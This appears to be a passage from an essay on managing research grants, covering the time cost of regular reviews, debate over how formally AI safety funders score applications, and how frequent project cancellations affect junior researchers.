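If the nonprofit's six staff meet for two hours every fortnight, they spend 26 × 2 × 6 = 312 hours a year in reviews. Re-examining the whole strategy on four full days a year adds 4 × 8 × 6 = 192 hours, for a total of 504. At about 1,700 working hours per person per year, this is roughly 5 percent of the team's time, worth about £45,000 a year at the grant's rates. If each person also prepared for an hour before each fortnightly meeting, the share would rise to about 6.5 percent.

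Over two years, the reviews take about seven months of one researcher's time, so they are worthwhile if they save one person from spending that long on something useless. That seems likely for a team of engineers working with a developer whose plans change every few weeks. It is more doubtful for six theorists, though monthly meetings would reduce the reviews to a little over 3 percent of their working time.

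The figures leave out the effect on morale. LSE's *Eight lessons on fostering learning in large research and development programmes* (2017) reports that people are more willing to take part in reviews when they see the reviews lead to action, and that overambitious systems discourage them. Twine and Ndindeng's *Review of Adaptive Management Approaches* (2025) suggests that the time reviews take is one reason why programmes at CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres, apply them unevenly. If three reviews in a row change nothing and bring no new information, the team should probably hold them less often.

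### Are AI safety funders too informal?

A funder that gives its grantees more freedom also relies more on its own judgement in choosing them. Some applicants rejected by the largest AI safety funders complain that this judgement is opaque. They say that funders explain rejections in a few general sentences, leave applicants to guess what results would count as success, and don't score applications against detailed written criteria. They also suspect that grantmakers with a background in research unconsciously favour research over political advocacy. They want funders to assign points to each criterion, state what earns them and share the scores, as many public agencies and conventional foundations do.

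The charge is somewhat overstated. By 2025 Coefficient Giving had published criteria for grants in AI governance, including an applicant's track record, theory of change and cost-effectiveness, although it weighed them as a whole instead of assigning points. The Long-Term Future Fund's assessors scored applications from −5 to +5, and the fund supported those whose average passed a threshold. But a single score shows only how much an assessor likes a proposal, not why.

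Defenders of informal judgement reply that if a funder awards points for meetings with officials, advocacy groups will hold more meetings, including useless ones. Some funds deliberately employ assessors who disagree about what matters, and a common scoring sheet could suppress that disagreement. Small funds also lack the staff to explain hundreds of rejections. The defenders' more basic objection is that nobody knows which criteria predict success. A malaria charity can count infections, but an alignment funder can't count the disasters it has prevented, so a points system may look more accurate than it is.

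The critics answer that a funder could score the quality of meetings as well as their number, and could override the total score if it wrote down its reasons. They are right that the lack of data is also a problem for grantmakers' intuition, since they get little evidence that would correct it. Honig's findings favour judgement where numbers are a poor measure of the goal, but they concern people close to the work, which a grantmaker reading an application may not be.

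A decision log would address much of the criticism without a points system. For each large grant, the funder could record its main reason, the best argument against the grant and a prediction to check at the first review. Longview Philanthropy, another AI safety funder, says it already makes quantitative predictions for the grants it recommends. A funder could also have two assessors judge the same 20 applications separately. If they often disagreed, that would show that an applicant's chances depend heavily on who reads the application, and clearer criteria would be worth the effort. Applicants who lost money have a stake in this argument, as do the funders who would have to do the extra work.

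A funder that offers adaptive grants should put its review standards in writing, however it handles new applications. Grantees can't make good use of the freedom to change their methods if they have to guess what the funder will judge them on.

### What frequent changes cost researchers

A sensible change of course can still harm the people who have to carry it out. A senior researcher who abandons a project usually has earlier work to show the next employer. Someone two years out of university who has worked on three abandoned projects may have no finished work to show, even if the team was right to stop each one. Researchers whose right to live in a country depends on their job have even more to lose.

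Long projects are also more likely to be cancelled at a review. Suppose a team reviews its work every quarter and each review has a one-in-five chance of ending any given project. A six-month project faces one review before it finishes, so it has an 80 percent chance of being completed. A one-year project faces three and has a 51 percent chance, and a two-year project faces seven and has a 21 percent chance. Reviewing the two-year project only once, halfway through, would raise its chance to 80 percent. The real gain would be smaller, because after a year the reviewers would have more reasons to stop the project. Devex's *Learning and adaptation* describes a similar danger in aid, where constant small trials can leave too little time to see whether a larger change is taking hold.

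A research lead can reduce the harm by putting senior staff on the projects most likely to end early. Junior researchers could each have one project that runs for at least nine months unless it fails a test agreed at the start or becomes unsafe. When the team stops a project, the grant should pay for about six weeks to write up the results, including negative ones, so that the researcher has something to show and others don't repeat the work. The log entry should name the people whose work is ending, because a director who has to name them is more likely to consult them before deciding.
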